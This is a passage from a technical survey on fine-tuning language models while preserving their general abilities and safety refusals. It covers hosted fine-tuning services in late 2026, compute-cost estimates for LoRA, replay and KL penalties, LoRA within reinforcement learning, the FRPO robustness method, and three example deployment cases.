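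Anyone with an open-weight model and the necessary data can use any of these methods. Safe LoRA is the most awkward to use because it needs both the unaligned and aligned versions of a model, and some developers publish only the aligned one.

### What hosted services offer in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to its schedule as of November 2026, the service stopped accepting new customers in May, and existing customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions shut down on 14 January, along with every model customers have tuned from them. RL on the service has probably ended already. OpenAI's customer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, lists o4-mini as the only model that supports it, and an August version of the schedule, *Deprecations*, gave o4-mini a shutdown date of 23 October 2026.

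A provider can run safety checks for its customers, as OpenAI does. Before training, a program screens the uploaded data. If it flags harmful requests regardless of the answers, it could reject refusals that would protect the model. After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories of harmful content, such as hate, violence and instructions for self-harm, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. Because the threshold is fixed, a model can become less safe and still pass. The categories also don't cover lost abilities, and OpenAI advises customers to run their own tests.

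Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Foundry service, on a different timetable. In mid-2026, Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* listed RL as generally available for o4-mini and by invitation for GPT-5. A job pauses automatically once training and grading have cost $5,000, but if the customer resumes it, there is no further spending limit. According to Microsoft, the customer can deploy a paused model only after a safety evaluation. Microsoft also let existing customers continue to tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026).

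Hosted RL can rule out some protections that work elsewhere. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* reports that customers couldn't use human graders, use other companies' models as graders, or mix SFT into an RL run. The last restriction rules out training on stored successful answers, which Shen and colleagues used to prevent skill loss.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells replay as a feature of Nova Forge, a service it announced in December 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Nova Forge*, 2025). Customers can mix Amazon's own training data with theirs during SFT or mid-training, starting from either an early version of a Nova model or a finished one. They can also run RL with their own reward functions and add safety guardrails. *The art and science of hyperparameter optimization on Amazon Nova Forge* (AWS News, 2026), a summary of the company's advice, recommends about 50% customer data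 and says the rest should always include examples of reasoning and instruction following.

AWS tested the mixing on a task that sorts customer reviews into 1,420 categories. The training set had 14,511 reviews and the test set had 861, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub, which reposted the study. Full fine-tuning on the reviews alone raised the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by 17 points but cut MMLU accuracy from 75% to 47%, according to AWS News' *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence* (2026). With 25% Amazon data in the mix, MMLU accuracy was 74% and the F1 gain was 12 points. Replay therefore preserved general knowledge but reduced the F1 gain by almost a third. The test measured retention only with MMLU, so it doesn't show whether the mixing protects refusals.

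Nova Forge access costs $100,000 a year, according to Trilogy AI's opinion piece *Is Nova Forge worth it?*. This seems to be the only published price. The piece recommends building the same thing from open-source tools. Customers of other fine-tuning services can get much of the benefit by adding general examples to the training file they upload.

### Computing costs

Training needs three calculations of about equal size for each weight matrix. One computes the output, one carries the error signal back to earlier layers, and one works out how to change the weights. LoRA replaces the last with a much smaller calculation for the adapter. For an $N \times N$ matrix and rank $r$, Thinking Machines puts the cost per token at

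$$3N^2 \text{ for full fine-tuning}, \qquad 2N^2 + 6Nr \text{ for LoRA}.$$

With $N$ at 4,096, LoRA takes 67% as much computing at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256.

Riemer and colleagues assume that the backward pass takes as much compute as the forward pass in full fine-tuning, but almost none with small adapters. LoRA would then need about half as much compute as full fine-tuning. Two thirds is more realistic, because the error signal still has to travel back through the frozen weights.

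In one paper's accounting, replaying $\rho$ passages per task example multiplies training compute by $\rho + 1$. A KL penalty multiplies the compute for full fine-tuning by 1.5, because the starting model needs its own forward pass in addition to the forward and backward passes of the model being trained. That figure counts all three passes equally. If the backward pass counts as two forward passes, the factor is 1.33.

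A KL penalty also requires a second copy of the model in memory under full fine-tuning. With LoRA it doesn't, because switching off the adapter restores the starting model. The extra computing is probably not as small as Riemer and colleagues argue, because the adapter changes the inputs to later layers, so the program still has to run the starting model separately.

RL has to generate and score several answers to each prompt, then train on them. With $G$ answers per prompt, each as long as the SFT answer, RL takes about $G(1+3)/3$ times as much compute as full SFT, or $G(1+2)/3$ times with LoRA. The table gives estimates calculated this way for one pass through a set of prompts, with plain full fine-tuning as 1. They assume that all examples are equally long, the adapter is very small and the grader is a simple program.

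| Method | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| SFT with 3% safety examples | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| SFT with one replayed passage per example | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| SFT with a KL penalty on the task data | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| SFT with both equal replay and the penalty | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| SFT on one fresh answer per prompt | up to 1.33 | up to 1.00 |
| RL with 8 answers per prompt | 10.7 | 8.0 |
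| RL with 32 answers per prompt | 42.7 | 32.0 |

With 10,000 prompts and eight answers per prompt, RL requires generating, grading and training on 80,000 answers, compared with 10,000 reference answers in SFT. The difference in computing may be more than eightfold, because models generate answers one token at a time, which uses processors inefficiently, and RL answers can be much longer than demonstrations. But RL doesn't require anyone to write reference answers, which may cost more than the computing.

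In one training step of an example job in OpenAI's guide, o4-mini wrote about 500 answers with an average of 3,330 reasoning tokens each. The step took 732 seconds, including 227 for sampling, 402 for training and 102 for evaluation. At that pace, the job's 20 steps would take about four hours. The launch price was $100 an hour, according to VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini*, so the job would have cost about $400, plus a charge for the grader's tokens if the grader was an OpenAI model.

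LoRA saves more memory than computation. Full fine-tuning stores gradients and running averages for every weight, and usually needs about ten times as many processors as running the model. LoRA needs only slightly more than running the model. One server can also hold many adapters, so it is practical to keep a separate one for each task, as Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest.

Methods that protect safety-critical directions differ in how much compute they need. Safe LoRA needs only a few matrix multiplications after training. SafeGrad computes a second gradient and a KL loss, which more than doubles the training compute if the safety batch is as large as the task batch.

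### LoRA inside reinforcement learning

LoRA and RL work well together, at least for learning the new task. Thinking Machines used RL to train Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and MATH, and Qwen3-8B-Base on a larger set of mathematics problems, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, searching over learning rates for each. Even at rank 1, LoRA matched the best results of full fine-tuning on GSM8K and MATH. On the larger set, its training curves were almost identical at every rank.

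The researchers had expected this because RL provides little information. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit, however long the answer. With about 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each, the MATH run supplies at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million trainable numbers, more than enough to store that much information. SFT provides information with every token, so a large dataset can exceed the capacity of a small adapter.

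The low memory requirement also makes RL affordable for small groups. *Tina* used LoRA and RL to train reasoning models with 1.5 billion weights. These models matched and sometimes beat other RL models built on the same base, at a small fraction of the computing cost. The open-source training library TRL includes instructions for reproducing Thinking Machines' results.

A more recent study looks at what the two kinds of training do to the adapter. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight Llama and Qwen models on mathematics at rank 16, with four learning rates. They measured how evenly each update was spread over its 16 directions, using the effective rank

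$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Bigr), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the update's singular values. It is 16 if all directions are equally strong and 1 if a single direction does all the work. Under GRPO, the effective rank fell during training at every learning rate. Under SFT, it rose at the middle rates, where SFT also worked best for the models that benefited from it. At low rates, RL also changed which directions the update used much faster than SFT did.

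The researchers turned SFT into GRPO one step at a time to find what changes the shape of the update. Replacing the reference answers with the model's own correct answers barely changed it. The shape changed only when they subtracted the average score for each prompt, as GRPO does. Shenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, found that the source of the answers determined how much a model forgot. If both results hold generally, the shape of the update doesn't explain why RL causes less forgetting.

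Neither Thinking Machines' RL experiments nor the spectral study measured forgetting. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* provides some direct evidence. RL with a rank-32 adapter learned more and forgot less than SFT, but the study didn't test RL without the adapter. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) offers an indirect clue. In short runs on models with 1 to 3 billion weights, higher ranks moved the model's answers further from their starting point. Dropping the KL penalty saved time without reducing accuracy on reasoning tasks. By the table's count, dropping it would cut the computation in LoRA-based RL by about a quarter.

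Replay also combines well with other methods, as Riemer and colleagues found with a KL penalty and Luo, Gao and colleagues with RL.

### Training a model to withstand later fine-tuning

The methods so far all act during or after fine-tuning, so they protect a model only if the person tuning it uses them. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, instead change the RL that gives the model its safety behaviour in the first place. Their method, FRPO, looks for a model that would still behave safely after a moderate change of any kind. It maximises

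$$\min_{Q:\;\text{KL}(Q\|\pi)\le\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before safety training and $Q$ any model that later fine-tuning might produce within an average distance $\delta$. The reward $r$ is high for safe answers.

Checking every possible $Q$ would be impossible, but the inner minimum has a simple solution. For each prompt, FRPO replaces the average reward with

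$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\bigr],$$

which penalises occasional bad answers more heavily as $\lambda$ gets smaller. Suppose that one model always earns a reward of 0.9, while another earns 1 nine times out of ten and 0 the rest of the time. Their average reward is the same, so GRPO has no preference between them. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, FRPO scores the first at 0.9 and the second at only 0.45. The second model is more fragile because it already gives some harmful answers, and fine-tuning need only make them more common. With a very large $\lambda$, FRPO becomes GRPO, and it takes no more computing.

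Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen models with 7 billion weights on 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones, which were included to prevent over-refusal. They trained each model once with GRPO and once with FRPO, and the two methods produced about equally safe models. They then fine-tuned all the weights on Alpaca or GSM8K and averaged the results over three runs. The FRPO models kept more of their refusals in each case. The Mistral models reached 56.2% on GSM8K with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO, and their scores on three other tests of ability were within a point, so weaker learning doesn't explain the difference in refusals.

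The advantage also held across 48 combinations of dataset, learning rate, number of epochs and use of LoRA. But when the later fine-tuning was RL for helpfulness, FRPO kept the model safer only by making it slightly less helpful. The method also assumes that fine-tuning moves the model only a limited distance. The experiments used harmless data, so they don't show whether FRPO would keep a model safe if a customer trained it on harmful answers.

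FRPO can also protect other abilities. The researchers used RL to raise a Qwen mathematics model's MATH500 score from 56.6% to about 73%, then used SFT with a rank-16 adapter to teach it to code.

| Earlier RL on mathematics | MATH500 before coding | MATH500 after coding | Coding test after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0 | 42.3 | 62.5 |
| FRPO, λ = 10 | 73.0 | 44.5 | 62.2 |
| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0 | 64.5 | 62.4 |
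| FRPO, λ = 0.2 | 73.4 | 59.3 | 61.7 |

With the best $\lambda$, the model kept 22 more points in mathematics, though it still lost 8.5, and it learned to code equally well. FRPO therefore reduces the need for protection during fine-tuning but doesn't remove it. The best $\lambda$ was ten times the one for safety, which is consistent with the theory that $\lambda$ should be proportional to how much rewards vary.

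The researchers also combined FRPO with replay. They took about 100 prompts (5% of the safety training data), had each safety-trained model write new answers to them, and added the prompts and answers to GSM8K. FRPO with replay preserved the safety reward better than GRPO with the same replay. This result, which the paper shows only as a graph, suggests that a provider's preparation and a customer's replay can reinforce each other.

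A customer fine-tuning a hosted model can benefit from FRPO only if the provider has used it. Someone with an open-weight model could run FRPO before fine-tuning, but this requires a separate round of RL and a reliable safety grader.

### Three cases

A software company that wants an open-weight model to write code in the company's own programming language, and has automatic tests for the results, can use every method. RL with LoRA is the natural choice if the model already passes some of the tests. If the computing for RL is too expensive, the company can resample answers each epoch and train on those that pass. It can add replay and safety examples to either method. In both cases, it has to make sure that the model can't pass the tests without writing correct code.

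A law firm with 5,000 good client letters and no reliable way to score new ones has only demonstrations to train on, so it can't use ordinary RL unless it trusts another model to grade the letters. With an open-weight model, it can still use SFT at a carefully chosen learning rate, LoRA, replay, safety examples, a KL penalty and gradient surgery. LoRA with equal replay and a KL penalty would take about 1.7 times as much compute as plain full fine-tuning. Self-distillation would also give the firm on-policy data without a grader.

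A retailer that can use only a hosted service mainly controls its training data. It can add general examples and refusals to the data it uploads, or pay for a service that supplies the general examples. It can use RL if the provider offers it and accepts the retailer's grader. The provider decides whether to use KL penalties, gradient surgery or FRPO. The retailer can test the model's abilities and refusals before and after tuning, but it will have to repeat the tuning and the tests whenever the provider retires the underlying model.
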